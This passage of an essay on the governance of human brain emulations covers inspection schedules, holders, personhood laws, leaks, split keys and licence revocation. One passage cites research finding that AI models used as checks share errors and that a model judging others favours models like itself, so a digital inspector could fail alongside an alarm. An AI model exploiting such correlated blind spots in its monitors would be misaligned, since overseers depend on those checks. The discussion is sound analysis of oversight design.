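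Without such limits, discarding memories could make surveillance seem harmless enough to extend to everyone. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. Shulman notes that copied officials could provide one watcher for every other resident. He thinks they could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. An emulation that knew somebody might read its thoughts at any moment could also become afraid to think badly of its holder, and would then be less likely to complain.

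### Inspecting someone who lives a year in a day

At 365 times normal speed, an emulation would live through a year every day, so intervals that seem reasonable for a clinic become absurd:

| Clock time between visits | Subjective time at 10 times normal speed | Subjective time at 365 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (the FDA's plan for independent boards) | 50 years | 1,825 years |
| 2 years (British fertility clinics) | 20 years | 730 years |
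| 30 days | 10 months | 30 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 1 year |
| 2 hours | 20 hours | 1 month |

Surprise visits would rarely catch abuse in progress. If an emulation ran fast enough to experience a year in a day, and an inspector came on one random day in every 30, the holder could mistreat it for a subjective year with a 29 in 30 chance that nobody came. The tamper-proof record of starts should therefore also cover edits, restores, alarms and periods of isolation. Inspectors could then discover abuse later, though the record could not stop it at the time.

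Human inspectors could not keep up with many fast emulations. If an emulation lived through a subjective year each day, one visit per subjective month would mean 12 visits a day, or 1,200 a day for a hundred such emulations. A digital inspector could run at the emulation's speed and finish an hour's interview in about ten seconds of clock time. This is a stronger argument than privacy for Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to use digital inspectors.

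Until a trustworthy digital inspector exists, a regulator could work backwards from the number of visits it can afford. If an emulation should never go more than *T* subjective days without a visit, and inspectors can come every *C* days by the clock, its speed should not exceed

*T* ÷ *C*.

For example, if an emulation could go no more than 180 subjective days between visits and inspectors came every 30 calendar days, it could run at up to six times normal speed. A licence holder that wanted to run its emulations faster could pay into the inspectorate's budget for more visits, as long as it had no say in who made them.

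### Competition instead of a regulator

At first, almost everyone with the expertise to be an inspector will work for a holder or hope to. An inspector who expects to apply for a job with a holder may be reluctant to upset it. A rule against moving straight from the inspectorate to a holder would help, but it would also make inspectors harder to recruit.

Chomanski proposes to avoid this sort of capture by having more than one protector. He assumes that emulations could earn money by doing valuable work and would spend some of it on protection. Agencies would compete to sell them that protection. Each agency would watch how its rivals' clients were faring, because a badly protected emulation is a potential customer. An emulation that was unhappy with its agency could switch to another, so it would not have to rely on anyone's kindness.

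The scheme works best for emulations that are already fairly safe. An emulation that has used its right to refuse work may have no income, and even one that works may have little to spare. Shulman expects that in a competitive market people would copy productive emulations until wages fell to roughly the cost of running them. An emulation also needs the legal power to sign a contract and a way to contact the agency, and the worst holders would block every message. The agency would then need a right to enter the holder's computers, which only a state could grant. There would also be little competition while only a handful of emulations existed.

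Donors could hire an agency before the scan, just as parents buy insurance for a child, even if the emulation would be a different person from the donor. The endowment could pay the fees. Such an agency would closely resemble the advocate described above. Competition between agencies suits that job well because emulations may reasonably want different things from an advocate. A public inspector would keep the power of entry.

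Chomanski also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship, so that countries would offer them good conditions in return for tax. This would work only if the holder let the emulation's file leave. Countries could also compete for holders, who bring jobs and investment, by imposing fewer requirements on them.

### Lawsuits and voters

Chomanski proposes letting other people sue on behalf of animal emulations, which cannot hire anyone, and keep some of the damages. The reward would encourage people to look for abuse, but it would also give them a financial interest in abuse taking place. He suggests that companies selling liability insurance to the emulations' makers might help limit that temptation. He also worries that some countries would narrow the legal definition of abuse to attract research, and says he is not sure how to solve this.

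The same kind of lawsuit could help a human emulation whose holder had cut off its contact with the outside world. A plaintiff would still need evidence, most of which would be on the holder's computers, so these suits would work best after an inspector's report or a leak by an employee. A plaintiff might also settle quickly for little money, so a judge should have to approve any settlement, and most of the money should go to the emulation.

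Republican philosophers would instead address officials' misuse of power by giving citizens effective ways to contest what officials do. Chomanski doubts that this would help emulations much. Most voters know little about even basic policy, and few would spend the time needed to learn how well a regulator protects emulations who are strangers to them.

He may be asking too much of voters. A few determined people can contest a regulator's decisions if they have the right to information and to appeal, and an emulation's relatives might be very determined. Under the UN guidelines, prison inspectors' annual reports should go to parliament for discussion, and an emulation inspector's could too. But publicity has limits. The audit of American ethics boards led to a public meeting, yet there is still no agreed measure of whether the boards work.

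Emulations would care most about the rules on their treatment. Letting them vote would give politicians a reason to listen to them, but it would also let holders manufacture voters. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. All the copies of one donor could share a single vote, which would remove the electoral incentive to make more. But the majority would then outvote any copy that disagreed, including one that wanted stricter inspections because its own holder was mistreating it.

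## Limits on who may hold an emulation

A licence also has to limit who may hold an emulation, because even frequent inspections leave the holder unsupervised between visits. The holder controls the emulation's hardware, files and keys, and can therefore run, pause, copy or edit it without asking anyone.

The holder of an emulation may not be its owner, employer or carer. A data-centre company may own the machines but have no key to the files. An employer can direct an emulation's work over a network from another country. A sister who calls every evening may provide most of the care but have no access to the files. People may also dispute who owns a brain scan, as Gizmodo noted in its report of Sandberg's views. A thief who copies a scan becomes a holder without owning it.

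A licence can assign these roles to different parties. It is especially dangerous for one company to be both holder and employer, because an employer that can restore earlier versions of its workers never has to negotiate with them.

### Seven possible holders

No published scheme compares the candidates, so their conflicts of interest have to be worked out from what each would gain.

An emulation has the strongest reason to treat itself well. But if it held itself, it would have to enforce the limits on its own speed and copying, which exist partly to protect other people. It could also copy itself to get its dull work done, and would then hold the copy.

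A living donor could hold their own emulation only if someone invented a scan that left the brain intact. The donor and the emulation would start with the same values, but both would have claims to the same house, marriage and savings. Live Science reports that Sandberg has asked whether copies would share the original's property, and what would happen to a contract if one party were copied. A donor who held the emulation could settle such disputes by pausing it.

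Relatives may love the emulation, but they may also inherit whatever it doesn't spend. Love can also cause trouble. For example, a widower who held his wife's emulation might restore an earlier version after she told him she wanted to leave him.

The laboratory that made the emulation is best able to repair it, but has reasons to hide its mistakes. Its interest in the emulation may also fade once the research is finished, because the incurable "patients" that Sandberg describes in BioEdge would no longer help to refine the technology. An employer's interest likewise lasts only as long as the emulation's work is profitable.

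A state agency has no shareholders and is unlikely to go bankrupt, but if it held an emulation, the state would be inspecting itself. The state also runs police and intelligence services, which might want to know what the emulation knows. They could question a copy and then delete it, and the original would never find out.

An independent trust has the advantage that trustees must by law act for the beneficiary, and their own creditors usually cannot take the trust's property. But trustees who receive a percentage of the fund have a conflict of interest, because they earn more if they spend less on the emulation. Also, the beneficiary normally takes bad trustees to court, and an emulation may have no right to sue. Every American state has solved a similar problem for pets by allowing trusts for an animal's care that somebody else can enforce on its behalf. The emulation's advocate could have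 the same power.

A trust with fixed fees and an outside enforcer therefore looks like the best default holder. The laboratory would still have to hold the emulation while testing it, so its licence should set a date for handing over the files and keys to the trust.

### Hardware as a body

Sandberg made the main published proposal on who may hold an emulation. In the passage that Chomanski quotes, he suggests that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection over it, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". He adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant machines might help.

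An emulation could most easily own its hardware if it had a computer to itself. If it shared thousands of processors with other customers, there might be no particular machine for it to own. The law could then protect it like a tenant, whose landlord owns the building but needs a court's permission to evict anyone.

A tamper-resistant machine would keep the decryption key in a chip that erased it if anyone opened the case. The chip could also number each save and load only the latest, so that a holder could not erase a complaint by restoring an earlier one. Such chips are not perfect. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secret keys from SGX, a protected area built into many Intel processors.

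Encrypted simulation would be safer still. The computer would calculate on data that stayed encrypted, so even its operator could not read the emulation's thoughts. Such methods exist, but they are usually thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, or worse. If an emulation ran at a ten-thousandth of normal speed, one subjective day would take 27 years.

Chomanski's doubts about regulators apply here too, because ordinary people would have to create and enforce these protections. He asks why, if they could be trusted to do that, the emulation's creators couldn't be trusted in the first place.

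The objection is right that someone has to enforce ownership, but the same is true of every legal right, including an emulation's contract with one of Chomanski's competing protection agencies. Ownership also changes who needs help from others. If the holder owns the machine, it may switch the machine off, and the emulation has to find somebody to stop it. A holder who wants to sell a machine that the emulation owns has to find a buyer willing to handle stolen goods. Encryption also reduces the need for trust, because engineers who build a chip honestly cannot easily be bribed to open it years later.

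### Laws that deny personhood to AI

An emulation would need some legal status to own a computer or sign a contract with a hosting company, and several American states have passed or considered laws that deny that status to AI. Idaho passed the first in 2022, forbidding the grant of personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024) bars any governmental entity, including courts and the legislature itself, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI or an inanimate object (definitions in Counsel Stack, *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101*, 2026).

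Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's tracking page *HB 849*, the definition of "person" in the state's code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine. In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending and counted North Dakota among the states with a ban. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing their bill, which now only defines "person" in general terms.

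Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but the state adopted almost no AI rules that session, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the sponsor hopes to revive some of his ideas. A Missouri committee had approved a bill by early April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports that the White House opposed a separate bill in Missouri's Senate. The last hearing listed in the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity* (2025) was in November 2025, and the bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it.

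The reach of these laws depends on their wording. Tennessee's definition of "person" excludes software programs, and an emulation is plainly one. But the definition only controls what "person" means in the state's code, so a later statute could give licensed emulations specific rights without calling them persons. In Idaho, a lawyer might argue that a copied human mind is not artificial intelligence, but a court could still treat the computer running it as an inanimate object.

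Under Utah's law, it is unclear whether an emulation could have even one enforceable right. Liebman describes two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so a single right to adequate care might make an emulation a person, a status Utah's courts could not recognise. On the bundle theory, personhood comes from a cluster of rights and duties, so a few protections might not be enough to create it. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which challenges the law, reads it broadly, as barring any legal right for anything that is not *Homo sapiens*. The case was still pending in June 2026.

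The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do the most damage. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computation, which easily covers an emulation. An AI system could not own or control property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Its assets would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, which for an emulation would usually be the holder. The bill also counts anyone who controls or operates an AI system as its "owner", and requires owners to keep control of systems that could affect people's welfare, a duty that a holder could cite as a reason never to release an emulation.

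A company might offer a way round some of these laws because, as Liebman points out, corporations remain legal persons under them. The donor could set up a company to own the hardware and require its directors to follow the emulation's wishes. In Ohio the directors would have to be human, since the bill would bar AI systems from the role. Directors could ignore the emulation's wishes, so somebody outside the company would need the power to dismiss them.

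The legislators had other concerns. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) names the sponsors' concerns in its title, and the sponsor in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies blaming their software for accidents. An exception for licensed emulations could address the Oklahoma sponsor's concern by keeping holders liable for harm. The Regulatory Review recommends that such laws include expiry dates, or a compulsory review if a scientific body finds that the understanding of AI minds has changed, but it found neither in any of the laws and bills it examined. The first working human emulation would be a sensible trigger for such a review.

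### One leaked file

A licence protects only the copies that the regulator knows about. If an employee takes the file and starts it elsewhere, the new emulation has no advocate, no welfare floor and no way to leave. The regulator can punish the original holder but may never find the copy. Sandberg, again as quoted by Chomanski, gives illicit copying as an example of a violation that might go undetected. Even after confirming who holds the licensed emulation, an auditor cannot rule out that someone else has a copy.

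The size of an emulation's file gives some protection against theft. Suppose a model used four bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses, an invented figure that is probably low. The file would be 400 terabytes, which would fill 14 hard drives of 30 terabytes each or take nearly four days to send over a ten-gigabit connection. A guard might notice the drives, or a network alarm might detect the transfer, but the alarm would offer little protection against a thief who controlled it.

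Time works against the holder, because even a small annual risk adds up over a very long life. If each of *n* holders has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file each year, the chance of at least one leak in *t* years is

1 − 0.99ⁿᵗ.

With one holder, the chance passes 50% after about 70 years. With five holders, each keeping a copy, it takes only 14.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger of brain emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation should be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour publishing the technology openly, which they think would make it safer if computers can be kept secure but might make it more dangerous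 if they cannot.

Eckersley and Sandberg write about catastrophe for society, which is a slightly different question from the welfare of a stolen emulation. Open software would let an emulation's advocate check what it was running on, and would make it easier for another holder to take over. It would also let a thief run a stolen file without writing the software. A regulator could accept that risk and allow open software while keeping every scan secret. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow hardware would also hinder thieves, since few have a supercomputer, but they could keep the file until computers improved.

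The short story *Lena* (2021), by the British writer qntm, describes what might happen after a leak. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the brain scan of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate who agrees to the procedure and survives it. His scan is the first to run successfully. Others begin to share it and experiment on it without his permission, and American courts rule that he has no right to control its use. It becomes a standard tool for routine mental work. Users prefer it because it wakes up cheerful and willing, and they lie to it about the date because it cooperates less when it learns the truth. Acevedo later regrets the scan and wants every copy deleted, but by then nobody can find them all.

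As a thought experiment, the story is a strong objection to relying on consent. Acevedo is capable, informed and enthusiastic, so he would probably have passed any check on donors. His good nature also makes the copies more useful to the people who exploit them. But most of the suffering comes from respectable organisations, which use the copies openly because the courts allow it. A law against running unlicensed emulations would not have recovered the leaked file, but it could have kept the scan out of ordinary businesses. A few criminals with a stolen copy could still do terrible things to it, though they would struggle to cause as much suffering as an entire industry.

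### Custody of brain data

Existing rules on brain data were not written for whole brains. Colorado and California both extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and both define it as information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. That definition would cover recordings researchers made before a destructive scan, but probably not the scan itself, which records the structure of a brain that has stopped working. Privacy rights also often end at death, when a scan file becomes most valuable.

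Privacy laws commonly let people demand the deletion of their data. In 2023, for example, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a company that sells brain-recording headsets, to delete a former senator's data. If a living donor had the same right over a brain scan, the donor could use it to have the emulation killed. Once an emulation is running, only the emulation should have the right to delete its files.

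The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026) that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim, and that governments need to consider the whole infrastructure, including devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices. The statement concerns technology that monitors or influences people's neural activity, not emulations, and it doesn't set rules for who may keep a brain scan. But its reasoning applies well to holding an emulation. A licence that covered only the keeper of the file would leave out the cloud company hosting it, which could switch the emulation off.

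### When limits leave too few holders

Strict limits could backfire because each holder the regulator rejects is one fewer supplier of what an emulation needs, which makes the emulation more vulnerable on Chomanski's account. A regulator that insisted on near-perfect security might approve only one holder, which could then offer the legal minimum and threaten to close if fined. Approving more holders would weaken that holder's position, but it would also raise the risk of a leak if each kept a full copy of the file.

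Splitting the key avoids part of this dilemma. Cryptographers can divide a key into shares so that any two of three, for example, will unlock a file, while one share alone is useless. A trust, the emulation's advocate and a court could keep one each. Suppose that over some period each keeper has a 5% chance of misusing its share and, separately, a 5% chance of losing it, and that the keepers act independently. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of shares matters:

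| Arrangement | Chance that keepers can misuse the file | Chance that nobody can open it |
|---|---|---|
| One keeper | 5% | 5% |
| Two keepers, both needed | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three keepers, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three keepers, all needed | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three keepers to unlock the file gives the best protection against theft, but it creates a one-in-seven chance of losing the emulation permanently. Requiring any two protects well against both theft and loss. However, real keepers might conspire, and a split key protects the stored file but not the running emulation.

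Holders can also fail, as the history of cryonics shows. In the 1970s, the Cryonics Society of California ran short of money and let nine bodies thaw in a cemetery vault at Chatsworth. Practitioners surveyed for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* did not count such failures among the most likely problems with preserving people today. Their three main worries were poor preservation even in good conditions, distance from the patient and badly performed procedures.

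A holder's bankruptcy would pose a different danger, because the emulation's files could be sold. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data were among the assets for sale. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought them, but a less sympathetic buyer might have won. A licence should therefore require that the holder never own an emulation's files and keys, which is another reason to put them in a trust. The emulation would still need somewhere to run, which the holder of last resort could provide.

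Giving the emulation sole control would remove the risk of a bad holder but leave it to look after its own machines. It could not replace a broken drive or restart the cooling system without hired help or a robot. With a thousand drives and a 1.5% annual failure rate, it would need about 15 replacements a year. A power cut would be worse, because if the only key to the emulation's file were in its memory, nobody could unlock the file to restart it.

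If emulations are allowed to hold themselves, a company could get rid of an unwanted one by giving it its freedom and an obsolete computer. The regulator should therefore allow an emulation to hold itself only if it has a maintenance contract, the money to pay for it, and somebody outside who can restart it. The emulation should choose that person and be able to replace them. It should never have to take sole control of itself to get away from a bad holder.

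## How the conditions depend on and undermine one another

As an imaginary example, suppose a country has adopted the consent exception with all six conditions and has licensed two companies, Arden and Brook, to hold emulations. Joan, a 68-year-old retired surveyor with pancreatic cancer, applies for a destructive scan, after which Arden will run her emulation at normal speed.

### The interview

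An independent assessor soon establishes that Joan has capacity and that nobody is pressuring her. Making sure she is informed takes longer, because she asks what her emulation could do if it disliked Arden. The licence would let it move to Brook. But when the assessor telephones Brook, she learns that it has no free hardware until spring and that its software cannot read Arden's files. The emulation would have a right to move that it could not use, so Joan cannot yet know what she is agreeing to. The assessor holds up the application for five weeks, until Brook promises in writing to take the emulation, along with its endowment, within 30 days of any request. If Joan had died during those weeks, a check meant to protect her would have prevented the scan.

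Brook's promise is also weaker than it looks, because both companies rent machines in the same data centre, and its owner could switch them all off. Chomanski counts extra suppliers as protection only if they are independent of one another. He allows one exception, when the suppliers are antagonists and each becomes more willing to help as the other becomes less willing. A regulator could encourage this by paying Brook a fee for every emulation that moves to it from Arden, though Brook would then profit from stirring up complaints.

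### The first month

Thirty days after the emulation starts, a questioner asks whether it approves of having been created and of continuing. The emulation asks what would happen if it said no. It should then be able to choose a pause, deletion or a move to Brook, but that week the regulator has stopped Brook from accepting anyone because of a security fault. The emulation says yes. Nobody has threatened it, and it may be sincere, but its answer shows only that it prefers life at Arden to being paused or deleted.

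A more careful interview would not change that, so the regulator should treat the approval as provisional and have someone ask again when Brook reopens. It should also consider emulations like Joan's before it bars a holder from taking newcomers, because penalizing Brook weakens the position of everyone at Arden.

### Four checks with one source

In the fifth month the emulation begins to feel burning pain in its virtual hands at night, badly enough to breach the welfare floor. The breach has no consequences unless somebody notices it, so the licence provides four checks. An automatic alarm monitors the model brain for signs of pain, the emulation fills in a monthly questionnaire, an inspector studies the logs, and an advocate meets the emulation in private. But all four depend on Arden. Its engineers set the alarm's threshold, its server delivers the questionnaire, it exports the logs, and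 the private meeting room is a program on its machines.

Suppose each check catches 80% of cases of serious mistreatment and misses 20%. If the checks are independent, the share of cases that all four miss is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16%. If all four rely on Arden's information and fail together whenever it is false, they could miss up to 20%, which is 125 times as many. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do a similar calculation for methods of making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

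Real checks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that a single cause defeats every barrier from the chance that the barriers fail independently. If a shared cause defeats all four of Joan's checks in a fraction *q* of bad cases, the share they miss is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.0016.

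If Arden gives everyone false data in 2% of bad cases, the four checks together miss about 2.16% of bad cases, and the false data account for more than nine-tenths of those misses. Adding a fifth check of the same kind would reduce the miss rate only to 2.03%, while halving how often Arden gives false data would reduce it to 1.16%.

A regulator may therefore do better with a mediocre check that has its own source of information than with a good one that relies on the holder. Dung and Mai recommend similar priorities for safety research. Joan's brother is the independent check here, because he talks to the emulation every evening and keeps a diary at home. Suppose somebody like him would notice only half of all cases. If the official checks had failed together and let 20% through, he would reduce that to 10%, while another check on Arden's data might not reduce it at all. Arden carries his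 calls and could tamper with them, but faking a nightly conversation with someone who knew Joan for 60 years would be harder than leaving a few rows out of a log. However, he is slow, and writes down three weeks of complaints before he calls the inspector. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* points out that an independent barrier can still fail by acting too late.

Replacing the human inspector with software could bring back a shared weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five AI coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of one program in three programming languages. Different versions often failed together. The paper adds that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If Arden's alarm and a digital inspector came from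 similar models, the inspector might well miss whatever the alarm missed.

The human inspector finally confirms the pain by moving the emulation to her own machine, where Arden cannot filter the readings. A right to enter Arden's building would not have been enough. HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022) for embryo research let inspectors enter a centre, examine its equipment and records, and watch the work. This is a reasonable way to check on frozen embryos, but someone walking round a data centre sees only racks of computers. The conditions also allow 28 days to answer a written request for information, and an emulation could be in pain for that whole time.

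### Backups, private thoughts and the freedom to move

To prove the breach, the inspector records the emulation's brain activity, with its permission. The recording also contains the emulation's low opinion of Arden's manager and its plan to leave. Arden is entitled to see the evidence against it. Unless somebody can separate the pain readings from the rest, the inspection will give Arden the thoughts that the emulation most wanted to hide.

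The emulation's permission may also be worthless if somebody has manipulated the emulation, and the inspector may have to read its mind to find out. She could instead load an old save, feed it the recorded inputs and see whether it reaches the emulation's present state. A mismatch would suggest an edit without anyone having to interpret the emulation's thoughts. But the replay would be a running mind, and if it covered the fifth month, that mind would go through the pain again. She should replay minutes rather than weeks, and only where other records give her a reason for suspicion.

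Arden saves the emulation every night and keeps each save at three sites, so that the emulation would lose no more than a day to a fire or a crash. After eight months there are about 240 saves, or 720 files. The emulation wants Arden to erase the ones from the fifth month, because anyone who started one would wake a mind in pain. The regulator won't allow it, since those files are the best evidence against Arden.

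Complete deletion would be harder still. If a search had a 99.9% chance of finding and erasing each file, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 720 survived would be

1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 51%.

Keeping only the last seven nights would leave 21 files and reduce the chance to about 2%. Arden could instead encrypt every save with one key and delete them all by destroying the key, but accidentally losing the key would make every backup useless.

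Bostrom and Shulman would prefer developers to store the full state of at least today's most advanced AI systems when shutting them down, so that the systems could be revived later. They think it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of the running budget on this. Doing so could be a kindness to a system that cannot say what it wants, but an emulation that had asked to be deleted would have reason to fear being stored this way.

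In the ninth month the emulation asks to move to Brook, which has reopened. Arden's security rules forbid anyone to send a whole mind off the site, and an alarm blocks the transfer. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy can amount to kidnapping when the software is a digital mind, but a network alarm cannot distinguish a kidnapping from a voluntary departure. A request from the emulation, confirmed by its advocate, would usually be enough to establish that the move is voluntary. The licence should also set a deadline for the transfer, so that Arden cannot cite security to delay it indefinitely.

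Arden then argues that the emulation is too unstable to survive the move. But if Arden knew this, it should have reported the instability under the welfare rules. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* finds a similar weakness in the best defence Emma's makers have for destroying so many versions of her. They could argue that their other mistreatment had left her worse off alive than dead, but they would then be admitting the mistreatment. Here the conditions reinforce one another, because a holder's excuse for breaking one may be evidence that it has broken another.

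| Condition | What it depends on | Who could verify it | Main harm it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the donor | A welfare floor and an exit that already exist, so that the donor knows what they offer | An assessor paid by the regulator | Delay that costs a dying donor the scan |
| Ratification | A tolerable exit and a full record of starts | An outside questioner, who may be unable to detect earlier editing | A motive to engineer approval |
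| Welfare floor | Inspection and a secure endowment | An inspector for living conditions, a trustee for money, and nobody with certainty for feelings | A motive to edit away distress |
| Exit | A second holder with room, compatible software and separate hardware | An inspector for the pause switch, but nobody for the erasure of every old copy | Deletion of emulations that complain |
| Oversight | Evidence the holder cannot control, and somewhere to put emulations if a holder loses its licence | Outside auditors, by planting harmless breaches | Loss of mental privacy |
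| Limits on holders | Inspection of everyone with access to the files or machines | The regulator for licensed copies, but nobody for stolen ones | Too few holders for an emulation to move between |

Four of the six conditions (donor checks, ratification, exit and oversight) depend on the emulation having somewhere else to go. This matters most when a regulator wants to close a holder down.

### Withdrawing a licence while somebody is running

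The regulator discovers that Arden's engineers knew about the pain and raised the alarm's threshold to hide it. A fertility clinic or laboratory that lost its licence for something comparable would stop work. If Arden stops work, its 40 emulations stop too, and its lawyers point out that Brook has room for ten. A regulator with nowhere to put the other 30 may hesitate to withdraw the licence, and Arden will then have less reason to obey any of the conditions.

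The HFEA faced a milder version of this problem in March 2024, when it immediately suspended the licence of Homerton Fertility Centre in London because of the potential risk to patients, eggs, sperm and embryos. After an inspection a year earlier, it had recommended renewing the licence for three years without additional conditions. Patients who had started medication could finish their treatment, and the clinic had to keep storing eggs, sperm and embryos safely. In May, the HFEA (2024) kept the suspension in place until August. Unless patients arranged to move their embryos, the embryos stayed with a clinic that the regulator did not trust to treat new patients. Frozen embryos do not suffer while they wait, but an emulation in the same position would spend five months with a holder that had hidden its pain.

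British law also allows the regulator to order a transfer. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, it can make a former licence holder hand over everything it kept, but it can impose duties on another clinic only if that clinic agrees. Similarly, the HFEA's conditions require a research centre that stops work for any reason to send its embryos and their records to another licensed centre, but cannot force another centre to accept them. Joan's assessor obtained Brook's agreement before the scan, and the regulator should have insisted on similar agreements for all 40 of Arden's emulations. Under the Act, if a licence ends because its holder has died or dissolved, anything the licence would have permitted remains lawful until the regulator gives instructions. An emulation law should extend this rule to revoked licences, because otherwise a technician who kept the emulations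 running overnight would be committing an offence.

Research animals are a closer comparison, because they need care every day. The *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) requires countries to ensure that animals' welfare does not get worse when a laboratory loses its authorisation. In Britain, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* gives this duty to the minister who revokes the licence, who can act directly to protect the animals if the holder cannot or will not. This standard is too low for emulations because it allows existing suffering to continue, and Joan's emulation needs somebody to bring it back above the welfare floor.

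In October 2025 Ridglan Farms, a Wisconsin company that bred beagles for research, agreed to give up its state breeding licence from the following July to avoid prosecution for mistreatment, which it denied. ABC News' *Wisconsin beagle farm closing, hundreds of dogs to be sent to Florida* (2026) reports that a rescue group bought about 1,500 of its more than 2,000 dogs for an undisclosed price and later agreed to take the last 475. CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life* (2026) reports that the farm had faced nearly 500 state violations but no federal enforcement, and that the final 155 dogs had moved by mid-August. The dogs got out because a charity had the money and space to take them and the owner was willing to let them go. Nobody should have to buy emulations from a holder that has mistreated them, since the holder would profit from its victims. If a trust owned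 the emulations' files, Arden could not sell them.

The regulator has three options for Arden's emulations. Transfer to Brook is best for those that want it, but Brook will be tempted to fill its ten places with the emulations that earn the most. The regulator should allocate the places itself, starting with the emulations that Arden has harmed.

A public holder of last resort could take the other 30 emulations. If it had enough hardware to run ten at normal speed, it could run all 30 at a third of that speed while it looked for more hardware. Putting a public manager in charge of Arden's machines and staff would be quicker still, because nobody would have to move. But the inspectors would then have to be independent of the state, and the manager would inherit any hidden changes that Arden had made to the software.

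A pause would be the fastest and cheapest option, and would stop the pain immediately. It would also be the easiest to prolong, because paused emulations cannot complain and a regulator short of places has little reason to hurry. The regulator should pause an emulation against its wishes only in an emergency, and for a few days at most.

In the tenth month a public manager takes over Arden, and Joan's emulation agrees to a four-day pause while its file travels to Brook. The manager has kept some of Arden's old machines as a public refuge in a separate building, so the emulation has somewhere to go if it dislikes Brook. At the end of its first year, a questioner asks it about ratification again. It wants to continue, but it does not approve of having been created, because it thinks Arden should have waited until its engineers could model hands properly. The court trying Arden still has the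 saves from the fifth month, and the emulation still wants them erased.
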